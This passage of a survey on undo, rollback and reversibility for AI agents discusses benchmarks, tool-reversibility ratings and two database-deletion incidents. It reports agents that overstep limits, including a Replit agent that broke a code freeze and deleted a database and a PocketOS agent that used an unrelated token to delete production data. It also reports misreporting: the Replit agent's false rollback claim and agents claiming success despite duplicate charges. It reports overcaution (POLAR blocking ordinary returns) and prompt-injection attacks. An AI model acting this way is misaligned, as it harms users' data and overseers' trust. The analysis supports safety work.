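| Both | 36.7% | 76.8% | 79.7% |

Every model did best with both. Together they raised DeepSeek-V3's score by 8.9 points, over twice the sum of their separate gains. For Qwen3.8-27B the combined gain equalled the sum, and for Qwen3-14B it was less than the sum. Three points is only about eight tasks, so I wouldn't put much weight on the smaller gaps.

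The choice of checkpoint mattered as much as the ability to go back. With Qwen3.8-27B, the version with memory but no rollback solved 75.6% of the tasks. Adding a rollback that always returned to the start lowered this to 71.6%, and adding one that picked a checkpoint in a single pass, without first narrowing the range, lowered it to 72.0%. The paper also proves that the best policy with a free choice of checkpoints does at least as well as the best policy with a restricted choice. This follows from having more options, and it doesn't establish whether a real model will choose well.

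On ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3, RIR averaged 0.9 rollbacks per task, compared with 2.9 for GA-Rollback. It used about 10 model calls for reviews and other recovery work, in addition to the agent's 42 steps.

Scheduled reviews seem to have been worth running. When only the agent could request a review, the success rate fell from 76.8% to 73.4% with DeepSeek-V3 and from 79.7% to 73.4% with Qwen3.8-27B.

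### Leaving the decision to the agent

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from a month earlier, left these decisions to the agent. The agent has one tool that lists earlier checkpoints and another that restores one, along with a note the agent writes for itself. Each checkpoint covers the context and the files in the agent's working directory.

The agent had help noticing its mistakes. The researchers built MettleBench, a benchmark of 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 hidden checks each. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a program ran the checks in order and described the first failure. The agent then had to decide whether to repair the current work or go back. A run ended in failure if the same check failed five times in a row. Agents in ordinary use often have no such program, so the results are better evidence of how well an agent recovers from a known failure than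 of how well it detects one.

| Strategy after a failed check | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows why an intermediate checkpoint can be better than either alternative. The agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images, then catalogue a set of files without changing them. Six of the files were deliberately malformed, to test that the library rejected them. Under all three strategies, GPT-5.4 mini repaired the library but had trouble with the catalogue:

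- The agent that continued had run the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. It made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals.
- The agent that restarted got the original files back each time but lost its repairs to the library. It failed in various ways over 26 restarts.
- The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake with the setting, then returned to just before it ran the program. It kept the repaired library, recovered the original files and passed every check.

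In a more controlled test, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had already failed and resumed each from identical copies of its final state. Agents that could only continue rescued 4 of them, while agents that could also go back rescued 15.

The team also tested AgentRewind with parts disabled. Without the agent's notes, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 87.8% to 51.2%. Without restoring the files, it fell to 43.9%. An agent that never went back succeeded 62.2% of the time, so restoring only part of a checkpoint can evidently be worse than restoring nothing. When the files were not restored, the harness removed the record of recent work from the context but left the results on disk, so the agent's context no longer matched its files.

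MettleBench probably suits AgentRewind unusually well because its tasks include many ordinary operations that destroy information, such as rewriting a repository's history. Every task can still be solved without going back, however. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers built, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate by less, from 78.7% to 83.1%, while restarting with notes lowered it to 70.8%.

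### Undo and retry in the cloud

RIR and AgentRewind depend on a model to judge whether a run has gone wrong. When software can measure the damage, a fixed rule can decide instead. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies such a rule to agents that repair faults in cloud systems, where a bad repair can turn a partial failure into a complete outage.

They define the severity of a system's state $s$ as

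$$\mu(s) = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L,$$

where $A$ is the number of active alerts, $V$ the number of broken service guarantees, $L$ the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights are positive. A complete outage has infinite severity.

Each attempted repair is a sequence of at most 20 commands. The software records the state before the first command and measures severity again after the last. If severity is no higher than before, the software keeps the repair. Otherwise an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent. Chen and colleagues call this rule *transactional no-regression*.

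Severity may rise during an attempt, because a good repair sometimes has to shut something down first. In one example, an upgrade takes severity from 15 to 22 and then down to 11, so the software keeps the upgrade. In another, the agent installs a faulty program and severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the software restores the original state.

Since no attempt can end with a higher severity than it started with, no series of attempts can either. The proof holds only if undo restores the earlier state exactly and only one agent changes the system at a time. To make exact undo possible, STRATUS refuses commands it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

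The guarantee covers only what the formula measures. In the table migration, dropping the `email` column could have passed this test if nothing had tried to use the column before the software measured severity. The guarantee also applies only between attempts. Severity was 30 while the faulty program was running, and undoing the installation wouldn't help customers whose requests had already failed.

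To see how much the undo contributed, the researchers gave three versions of STRATUS, all using GPT-4o, the same 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retry without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Undo and retry | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

The extra attempts solved seven more problems with undo but only one more without it, when each retry began from whatever the last failed repair had left behind. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the difference is large, and the versions without undo had the same model and tools. Still, the benchmark's own reference agent did well without undo, solving six of the problems.

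STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 problems on a second benchmark, ITBench, but that result is less convincing. In eight ITBench problems, restarting the failing components was enough, because the program that injected the faults didn't recognise the restarted components and so didn't inject faults into them. A real configuration error would have remained after the restart. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey that includes STRATUS, notes that the evidence for this kind of safeguard comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

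### What a restore leaves behind

Researchers can reset all of these environments. RIR often restores a checkpoint in ALFWorld or ScienceWorld by resetting the simulation and repeating every action up to that point. If one of those actions were a real payment, repeating it would pay the recipient again. AgentRewind avoids this by reading the earlier results from a log instead of repeating the actions. But neither method can recall a payment or an email that the agent sent after the checkpoint, and the resumed agent may send it again.

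*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank. An agent transferred money, and the harness then restored a checkpoint from just before the transfer. The bank could reject a duplicate request if it had the same reference number as the original. But the restored agent generated a new number, so the bank treated the second request as a new transfer. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The paper also found reports of repeated tool calls or related problems in 12 widely used agent frameworks, none of which guaranteed that an outside action would happen only once.

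*Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that saving checkpoints at a different moment doesn't solve the problem. If the harness makes a payment and then records it, a crash between the two steps leads to a second payment. If it records the payment first, a crash can leave the payment unmade, and the restored agent will skip it.

The duplicate can also be hard to detect from the software's own records. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a workflow framework that, according to its documentation, would resume without repeating completed work. After a crash, it repeated a completed step. The framework's counter still showed the correct total because the framework had rebuilt it from the beginning. Only a separate record of outside effects showed that the step had run twice.

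### Making a request count once

The standard remedy for repeated requests is an *idempotency key*, which conventional programs attach to each one. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the original result without acting again.

A key works only if it stays the same after a restore. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and the approximate time. An agent that rewords an email, or sends the same email much later, would therefore produce a different key. It is safer for the harness to assign a key to each intended action and store it outside the checkpoint.

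When a service doesn't accept keys, the agent can check whether the action has already happened before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works when a request times out or fails in some other unclear way. The tests covered nine recent models and six simulated services, including billing and email. The strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs when it had already taken effect and a check could reveal it, but in 56% when the original request was still on its way.

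Better checking can't fully solve the second problem. Suppose an agent charges a customer, the request times out, and the list of charges shows nothing. The agent can't tell whether the request was lost or will arrive in a few minutes. It must retry a lost request, but retrying a slow one will charge the customer twice. Waiting helps only if the agent knows how long a request can take. If the retry has the same key as the original request, the agent can safely send it at once.

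When Li changed the services so that every such request could carry a key, the agents used keys in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. In all the remaining duplicates, the agent had left the key off its first request or changed it on the second. The agents rarely noticed the duplicates they caused, and reported success in 90% of the runs that contained one. These agents still had their first attempt in their context, whereas a restored agent may have no record of its first attempt and so no reason to check for a duplicate.

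The harness therefore also needs a log of outside effects that survives every restore. Zheng and colleagues propose that a small model compare each new request with this log. If the request has the same purpose as one already carried out, the harness returns the earlier result. If it differs in substance, the harness blocks it until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work. They haven't yet built or tested this, and the comparison could err in either direction. For example, if the model wrongly finds a match, the harness might suppress a second payment that was due.

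*Always-On Agents* recommends linking each outside effect to the records that justified it. In the table migration, this would connect the misdirected renewal notices to the plan that specified the wrong column, so whoever found the error could list the customers who needed a correction.

The log would also have to change what the agent remembers. Suppose the harness restores the customer table and the context to step 39. The agent should forget that the `email` column is missing, since that is no longer true, but remember that the renewal notices went to the old addresses, since the restore didn't recall those emails. RIR's memory treats events on an abandoned branch as history and not as a description of the present, which works in a simulation where the restore undoes everything. An agent with access to real email needs to know which of its actions the restore has undone, and that depends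 on the tools it used.

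## Rating 536 agent tools by whether their effects can be undone

You can rarely tell from a tool's name whether a restore will reverse what it did. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tried to record this in advance in *Can You Undo It?*. Their registry, released in November, rates 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They include tools for reading files, changing databases, saving versions of code and controlling a web browser.

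Each rating assumes that the tool does what the agent requests. The ratings therefore cover mistakes such as an agent telling a database to drop the wrong column, but not malfunctions such as a database dropping a column the agent didn't specify.

### Three conditions for an exact undo

According to Waghmare and Sufi, an agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if three things are true:

1. Someone or something recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
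2. The party taking the action can already write that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

In the table migration, a copy of the customer table from step 39 is the required record. But if only an administrator may overwrite the live table, the agent still lacks the authority to restore it. The same is often true when an agent has an audit log, because the log contains every old value but access to it doesn't include permission to restore them.

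The renewal notices fail the third condition, because strangers have already received them.

### Five classes of tool

The registry sorts tools into five classes, from R0 to R4. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a different degree of independence for each.

| Class | What the agent can do about the effect | Example | Suggested rule | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | There is nothing to undo | Show pending changes to code | Act freely | 333 (62%) |
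| R1, restorable | Restore the earlier state exactly | Save a version of code | Act, then notify | 31 (6%) |
| R2, compensable | Reach an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Create a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 (3%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Recover only with a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Close a browser tab | Ask every time | 39 (7%) |
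| R4, irreversible | Neither recall the effect nor make up for it | Overwrite database rows | Never act alone | 115 (21%) |

Most of the tools only read. Of the 203 that change something, 115 (57%) are in R4. This figure counts tools, not calls, and a tool's basic rating reflects the broadest thing it can do, so it doesn't mean that most changes agents make are irreversible. Tools the registry doesn't cover also usually get R4.

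The rating also depends on what the company has saved. The tool for overwriting rows in SQLite, a small database system, makes each change permanent before it returns, so a later rollback command cannot undo it. But when the researchers saved the old values first, they could restore them. A company can lower a tool's rating by confirming before every call that it has a copy. If the copying fails, the original rating applies. Saving a copy cannot lower the rating of an action that discloses something to outsiders.

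The protocol already gives developers a simpler way to warn about a tool's effects, by marking it as read-only, as destructive, or as able to reach the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into their classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from their own rating for 118. The marks cannot express compensation, so all 13 R2 tools in the comparison were rated differently. For 20 tools, an agent relying on the marks would have gone ahead where the registry calls for approval.

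### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are drafts that the researchers prepared with AI assistance. Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, checked a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, 139 by approving batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. Even so, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry. Sufi's rating was higher for 67 tools and lower for 6.

That is 51% agreement, but it understates agreement across the whole registry. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, which are easier to rate. Weighting each class by its size in the registry gives about 74%.

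More worryingly, Sufi disagreed with the rating of 30 of the 31 tools in R1. This is the only class in which an agent may change something first and tell someone afterwards, so mistakes there matter most. Sufi moved 15 of the 30 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4, so an agent following the registry would use all 30 without asking, when Sufi would normally want approval first.

Some of the disagreement is about which effects to count. Suppose an agent edits a shared document and the software automatically notifies everyone who follows it. Under the registry's rule, the rating depends only on whether the agent can restore the document, but a reviewer who counts the notification as a disclosure will give a higher rating. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance and don't present the review as an independent test of accuracy.

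### Trying the undo

The researchers also carried out some of the undo procedures, which is better evidence than a second opinion. In the first case, the harness saved a copy of a text file and an agent then edited the file. In some tests, a colleague also edited it before anyone noticed the agent's mistake. The table shows the results of three ways of undoing the mistake.

| Later edit by a colleague | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has edited it since | Merge the versions |
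|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

Each result was the same for all four versions of the test file. Restoring the whole file always returned it to its original contents, so a test that compared only the contents before and after would have counted this as a perfect recovery, even though work was lost.

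The restore did harm even though all three conditions were met. The harness had a full copy and could write it back, and no outsider had seen the change. An exact undo is safe only if nobody has built on the changed state, or if the software can separate later changes from the agent's. Waghmare and Sufi treat protecting later work as a further requirement.

Deleting a new SQLite table to undo its creation restored the database when the table was simple. If the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite had also created an internal table to keep count, which remained, empty, after the deletion. This leftover table is probably harmless, but it is why the registry rates creating a table as compensable and not restorable. The result was worse when someone had added a row to the new table, because deleting the table erased that row and left the database looking exactly as it had before the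 agent acted.

The Git test found an error in the registry. Git records versions of code, and a *commit* is a saved version. The registry rates making a commit as R1 because a standard command, the soft reset, undoes it. In the test, the soft reset fully undid an ordinary commit, but not one that completed a merge, which combines two lines of work. While a merge is pending, Git stores information about which versions are being combined. The soft reset restored the files, the list of changes to be saved and the branch's previous position, but not this information. A programmer who then committed the files again would save the combined code without any record that it came from a merge.

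Undoing "the latest commit" also went wrong when a colleague had committed after the agent, because the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's. Checking first that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this.

These tests used small artificial files and databases, and the researchers chose cases likely to be revealing, so the results don't measure how often an undo fails in practice. But they show that someone has to test an undo command in the circumstances where an agent would need it before relying on it.

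### Sagas

Database designers had faced the problem of later work long before there were AI agents. A *transaction* is a group of changes that a database makes completely or not at all. To guarantee this, the database usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends, so a transaction that takes hours can keep everyone else waiting. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a transaction into smaller ones, $T_1$ to $T_n$, and giving each a compensating transaction, $C_1$, $C_2$ and so on. They called the whole sequence a *saga*. The system guarantees that it will run either

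$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$$

or, if the saga stops after step $j$,

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_2, C_1.$$

A customer who wants seats on five flights therefore gets all five or none. If the fourth booking fails, the system cancels the third, then the second, then the first.

Other customers can book seats while the saga is running, so the system can't cancel a booking by restoring the old number of reservations. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations, the saga adds one, and two other customers then book, bringing the count to 43. Restoring the count to 40 would erase the other customers' reservations, so the compensating transaction subtracts one instead, leaving 42. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* notes that, in general, the result need not match the state the database would have reached without the original transaction. For example, a traveller might have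 booked a different flight because this one looked full.

Garcia-Molina and Salem recognised that some actions are harder to compensate for than others. A company can follow a mistaken letter with a second one explaining the problem, and it can ask the bank to stop payment on a printed cheque. But there may be no way to compensate for firing a missile.

Compensation can also fail. If a compensating transaction contains a bug, running it again will probably produce the same error, and the saga can't finish or be cancelled. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest keeping an alternative version of the code, or having a programmer repair it while the saga waits. An agent that relies on an untested cancellation tool runs the same risk.

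### The reversibility ratio

Zhai and colleagues, whose theory separates an agent's context from the state of the world, divide actions into four classes that mostly correspond to the registry's. An action can change nothing, be exactly reversible, be compensable or be irreversible. They then define the *reversibility ratio* of a task $T$ as

$$\rho(T) = \frac{\text{tools that change nothing or are exactly reversible}}{\text{all tools available for the task}}.$$

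By this formula, the 536 tools in the registry would together have a ratio of 364/536, or 68%.

The ratio is easy to calculate before an agent starts work, but it doesn't reflect how the agent uses its tools. An agent with nine reading tools and one for sending email has a ratio of 90% whether it sends one message or several hundred renewal notices. Zhai and colleagues claim that a run of $n$ steps will include on average at least $(1-\rho)n$ actions that are costly or impossible to undo. That doesn't follow from the definition, because an agent may use some of its tools much more than others.

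The experiments changed the user's request partway through a simulated task, such as planning an event. If the agent had compensable tools, the new request conflicted with the first action it had taken using one of them. DeepSeek-V3 then either compensated for the conflicting action and every action after it before continuing, or undid everything and restarted. For comparison, some runs gave the agent the changed request at the start. A separate instance of DeepSeek-V3 scored the results from 1 to 5.

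| Reversibility ratio | Knew of the change from the start | Compensated and continued | Restarted | Steps wasted by restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.89 | 3.70 | 3.93 | 4.0 |
| 75% | 3.83 | 3.06 | 3.07 | 10.1 |
| 50% | 3.52 | 2.84 | 2.80 | 15.1 |
| 25% | 3.36 | 2.92 | 2.67 | 12.1 |

The gap between the first two columns is how much the score fell when the agent learned about the change late. It was 0.19 points when every action was reversible, 0.77 at a ratio of 75%, and 0.44 at 25%. So a late change did more harm when some actions were compensable, but lowering the ratio further didn't increase the harm. This makes sense because each new request was designed to contradict one particular action, and the number of other compensable tools had little effect on how hard that action was to fix.

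Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, since the agent can send a correction, but Waghmare and Sufi's registry puts intended delivery to outsiders in R4. Each classification fits some emails. A correction makes up for a wrong meeting time if it arrives before the meeting, but not for sending a customer's medical records to a stranger. Because the same tool can send either message, no single class is correct for it, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the more cautious one.

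### Searching for an inverse

A fixed rating can't take account of the particular booking or order that an agent wants to change. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe software that looks for a way to undo each action before allowing it. People who know the field first write down how each tool's effects could be reversed. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR searches these entries for a sequence of inverse actions and gives each step a score from 0 to 1:

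| How the entry says the effect can be reversed | Score |
|---|---|
| An exact inverse exists | $w$ |
| An inverse exists under a stated condition | $w$ if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another action compensates at some loss | $w(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$ |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here $w$ is the writer's confidence in the entry, and $w_{\text{loss}}$ is the size of the loss, such as a cancellation fee. If $w$ is 0.95 and the loss is 0.1, the score is 0.855. With a loss of 0.2 it is 0.76. The score of the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

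$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

POLAR blocks the call if the score is below 0.8 or if it finds no complete sequence. Taking the minimum makes sense because perfect inverses for three steps don't make up for a fourth step that can't be undone.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. POLAR raised the average score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. For the shop, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR had stopped it 150 times from processing returns of delivered goods, a normal part of the job, because a return has effects outside the system.

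Even the gains may have little to do with finding inverses. A separate test on the airline tasks removed so many entries that POLAR could find hardly any inverses and blocked almost every change. The average score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version, so a much simpler program that refuses nearly everything might have done as well. POLAR also never tests the inverse it finds, so it could approve a merge commit based on the same incomplete undo that the Git test exposed.

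### When the agent is a robot

Because a robot has no saved copy of the room to restore, it has to undo a mistake by moving objects, and it may not be able to reach them.

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained simulated robots to do a task and then return to where they started. Before each move, the software estimates how likely the robot is to be able to return. If the estimate is below a threshold, the software blocks the move and the robot goes back. With a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0, a robot in a small grid world would have needed 78% fewer resets by a person, and learning the task took no longer. When a simulated arm had to push a puck, the method matched the performance of ordinary training with half as many resets, but learned somewhat more slowly.

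The method assumes that the robot can succeed at its task and still return. That holds for an arm learning to push a puck around, but not for an agent whose job is to send invoices, because the agent can't succeed without doing something it can't undo.

A robot can also get into trouble that only someone else can fix. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an arm that pushes an object off the table. A person can pick the object up in a few seconds, but the arm can't reach the floor. The paper defines a state as irreversible if the robot can't get back from it to its starting conditions *on its own*. Physical reach plays the same role in this definition as authority does in the registry.

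They trained simulated robots to predict when they were in such a state and ask for help. The training needs examples labelled by a person, but labelling every moment would take far too long. Once a robot is stuck, it stays stuck until someone helps, so a person can look at the midpoint of a run and ask whether the robot could still have recovered. If so, the point of no return came later, and if not, it came earlier. Repeating this on the remaining half finds that point among 1,000 moments in about 10 questions. In a maze test, people would have had to answer 3,260 questions to label 200,000 states.

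On the object-handling tasks, the robots needed around 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods. In the maze, the software correctly marked the route to the goal as reversible, but it marked everywhere else as irreversible, including places the robot could easily have left. These labels helped the robot finish the maze by keeping it on the route, but they would be a poor guide to what it could undo.

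A robot may also be unable to reverse a mistake that is reversible in principle. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected over 2,000 situations in which robot-control models had made a mistake but could still complete the task. One of the models they tested, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeds on 95% to 98% of the standard versions of these tasks. On one set of tasks, it recovered in 56% of cases when it only had to try again, 25% when it first had to put an object back in place, and 8% when it had to clear away something else that was now in the way. On the hardest set, none of the six models recovered from a mistake of that last kind.

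Practising with a real robot is expensive because the robot may break things. *Recova* (2026) therefore has an agent explore failures and develop corrections in simulation, where mistakes can be rolled back, before testing the corrections on hardware.

### A draft, an email and a spill

The three conditions explain much of the difference between domains. Three example mistakes are an agent closing a browser tab with an unsent draft, an agent emailing the wrong person, and a robot knocking coffee over some papers.

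| Condition | Closed draft | Sent email | Spilled coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record of the earlier state | Only if the browser or website saved the text | Yes | At best a photo, which nobody can restore |
| Ability to restore it without help | Yes, if there is a saved copy | No, the message is in someone else's mailbox | Partly, by wiping the desk and refilling the cup |
| No outsider has seen or used the change | Yes | No | Possibly |

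Whether a draft can be recovered after its tab is closed depends only on what the software kept, because nobody outside has seen the text. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by closing and reopening tabs in three browsers. Chromium and Firefox restored text from an ordinary text box, but Safari did not. All three recovered the text if the page itself had saved every keystroke. None recovered an unsaved draft from an editor that supports formatting.

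The sent email is almost the opposite case. The sender has a perfect record of the message and its recipient, but the message is now in a mailbox the sender doesn't control. Even if the sender could delete it, the recipient may already have read it.

The spill would be a problem even in an empty building. The robot can compensate by cleaning up, and an office that has the documents on file can print them again, but reprinting won't restore a handwritten signature on a stained contract. The registry puts changes to physical things in R3 by default, which seems about right for a spill but too optimistic for a broken antique.

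These cases differ in whether a copy can restore what was changed. Software can copy a file exactly and easily, but it can't copy a physical object or remove a fact from someone's memory. Mistakes in a code repository are easier to undo because it keeps old versions automatically, and a programmer can usually restore them before anyone outside sees the code. A live database can be harder to restore because it may have no recent copy and other people keep changing it. A payment leaves a clear record, but getting the money back may require the recipient's consent.

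These differences depend partly on how the tools are designed. If a mail program waits 30 seconds before sending an email, the agent can cancel it during that time. STRATUS used the same idea when it moved files to a backup volume instead of deleting them. Zhai and colleagues conclude from their theory that the only way to reduce the unavoidable losses is to change the tools, by adding ways to compensate, making actions reversible by default or leaving irreversible steps until late in the task.

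### Reversible does not mean harmless

A reversible action can still cause permanent harm. If an agent switches off a hospital's patient alarms and switches them back on ten minutes later, the alarm system is exactly as it was, but a patient may have died in the meantime. Eysenbach and colleagues build their method on the intuition that reversible actions are safe because it is always possible to return to the original state. This is reasonable for a puck on a table but much less convincing for hospital alarms.

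The opposite error, restricting an agent too much, is also possible. For example, a shop's agent might send a receipt after every sale. Nobody can unsend a receipt, so the registry's rule for messages to outsiders would put it in R4, and the agent should never send one on its own. Almost any shop would find that absurd. POLAR's refusal to process returns is a real example of the same mistake.

The total harm of an action includes the damage done before someone repairs it, the effort and expense of the repair, and the damage that remains afterwards. Reversibility concerns only the last two, and it doesn't distinguish a trivial permanent effect from a terrible one.

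Waghmare and Sufi accept this and say that their classes don't replace a judgement of severity. But their scheme doesn't entirely separate severity from reversibility. R3 includes changes to access, passwords and the availability of services, even when an agent could easily reverse them. Under this rule, an agent would need approval to turn off the hospital's alarms. Approval is right in this case because an interruption could be dangerous, even if it would be easy to reverse.

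They also compared different rules for requesting approval, using recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 of these runs, an attacker's planted instructions had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The "approvals" column shows how often each rule would have interrupted 1,209 ordinary runs.

| Ask for approval before | Attacks caught | Approvals in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
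| Actions of high severity | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Any action that changes something | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Actions rated R2 or above, with a check for possible leaks | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The rule based on severity caught fewer than a third of the attacks. The last rule caught 11 more than asking about every change, all of them because it treats visiting a web page as a possible leak once the agent has read private data. A web address can contain that data, so requesting a page can reveal it to whoever runs the site. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the number of attacks caught fell back to 18. These counts are projections from old recordings in which nobody approved or refused anything, so they don't measure how much harm the rules would prevent.

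The last rule would still have interrupted ordinary work about 1.6 times per run. If people have to approve every receipt, they may stop reading the requests and approve an important one without checking it. Severity can help determine which actions need approval. A shop could let its agent send receipts without asking, even though they can't be unsent, while a hospital could require approval to silence an alarm that anyone could switch back on.

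## Two deleted databases: Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026

In two incidents that the people involved described publicly, an agent deleted a *production database*, which holds a live app's data. Both owners feared the data was permanently lost but later got it back.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies. In July 2025 he was making an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from a user's descriptions. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack. Lemkin had declared a "code freeze", which meant the agent should change nothing without permission. On 18 July he announced that the agent had deleted the production database. By SaaStr's count, the database held records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies.

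When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run `npm run db:push`, according to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). In projects of this kind, that command usually changes the database's tables to match the app's code, and it can delete whatever the code leaves out. The command reached live data because Replit used a single database for both testing and the live app, which SaaStr admits its team had never imagined.

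The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries returned nothing. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards from the text in its context, and Mao and colleagues found that agents often accept blame for faults even when their work was correct. Lemkin didn't publish the full sequence of prompts and actions, as The Stack points out, so outsiders can't check the explanation against a log.

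The agent then made a second mistake by telling Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin used the rollback, and it worked. LatestLY dates the post announcing the recovery to 18 July and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) dates it to 19 July, so the data came back within about a day of the first announcement.

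Replit's introductory documentation already stated that a rollback also reverts database changes, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had no access to the relevant internal documents. The agent gave a definite answer anyway, though it had no means of knowing whether it was right. If Lemkin had accepted that answer and started re-entering records, he would have had more work to lose each day, because a rollback discards everything done since the checkpoint. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

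Masad called the deletion unacceptable and, as NDTV reported, promised a refund and an investigation. Replit began to separate test databases from production ones, gave the agent access to its documentation, and started building a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. The separation was still in trial when heise online published *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*, and was due to reach all users within weeks.

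According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can read it only through a copy. But if the agent changes the structure of the test database, Replit makes the same changes to the production database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them. If an agent dropped the `email` column instead of `email_old` during testing, and the user didn't notice the mistake before approving the change, publishing the app could delete the live column.

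The rollback feature, too, now leaves the database unchanged by default, and Replit directs users to a separate procedure for restoring production data. The agent's claim about rollbacks was false in 2025 but would be much closer to the truth today. An agent that learned in training whether a rollback restores the database could easily be wrong after the next update, so it needs to look this up.

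### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder described how an AI agent deleted the company's database on Friday 24 April 2026 (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding program Cursor, was doing a routine task in the company's *staging environment*, a separate setup for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.

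To do this, the agent needed an access token, which is a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway one request, identifying the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Railway's software deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds.

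The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This explanation deserves the same caution as the one about panic, though it fits the request better.

Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so the backups seemed to be gone too. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had joined PocketOS in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment service was still billing them.

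More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches this description.

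| Copy of the data | Who could restore it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Backups on the same volume | PocketOS, until the deletion | They disappeared from PocketOS's dashboard |
| Backup from three months earlier | PocketOS | PocketOS was running on it by Saturday |
| Railway's offsite "disaster backups" | Only Railway | They apparently supplied the data recovered by Monday |

Abdelwahab doesn't say outright which copy Railway used, but explains that the company keeps disaster backups for every customer and that the deletion had only made backups look unavailable.

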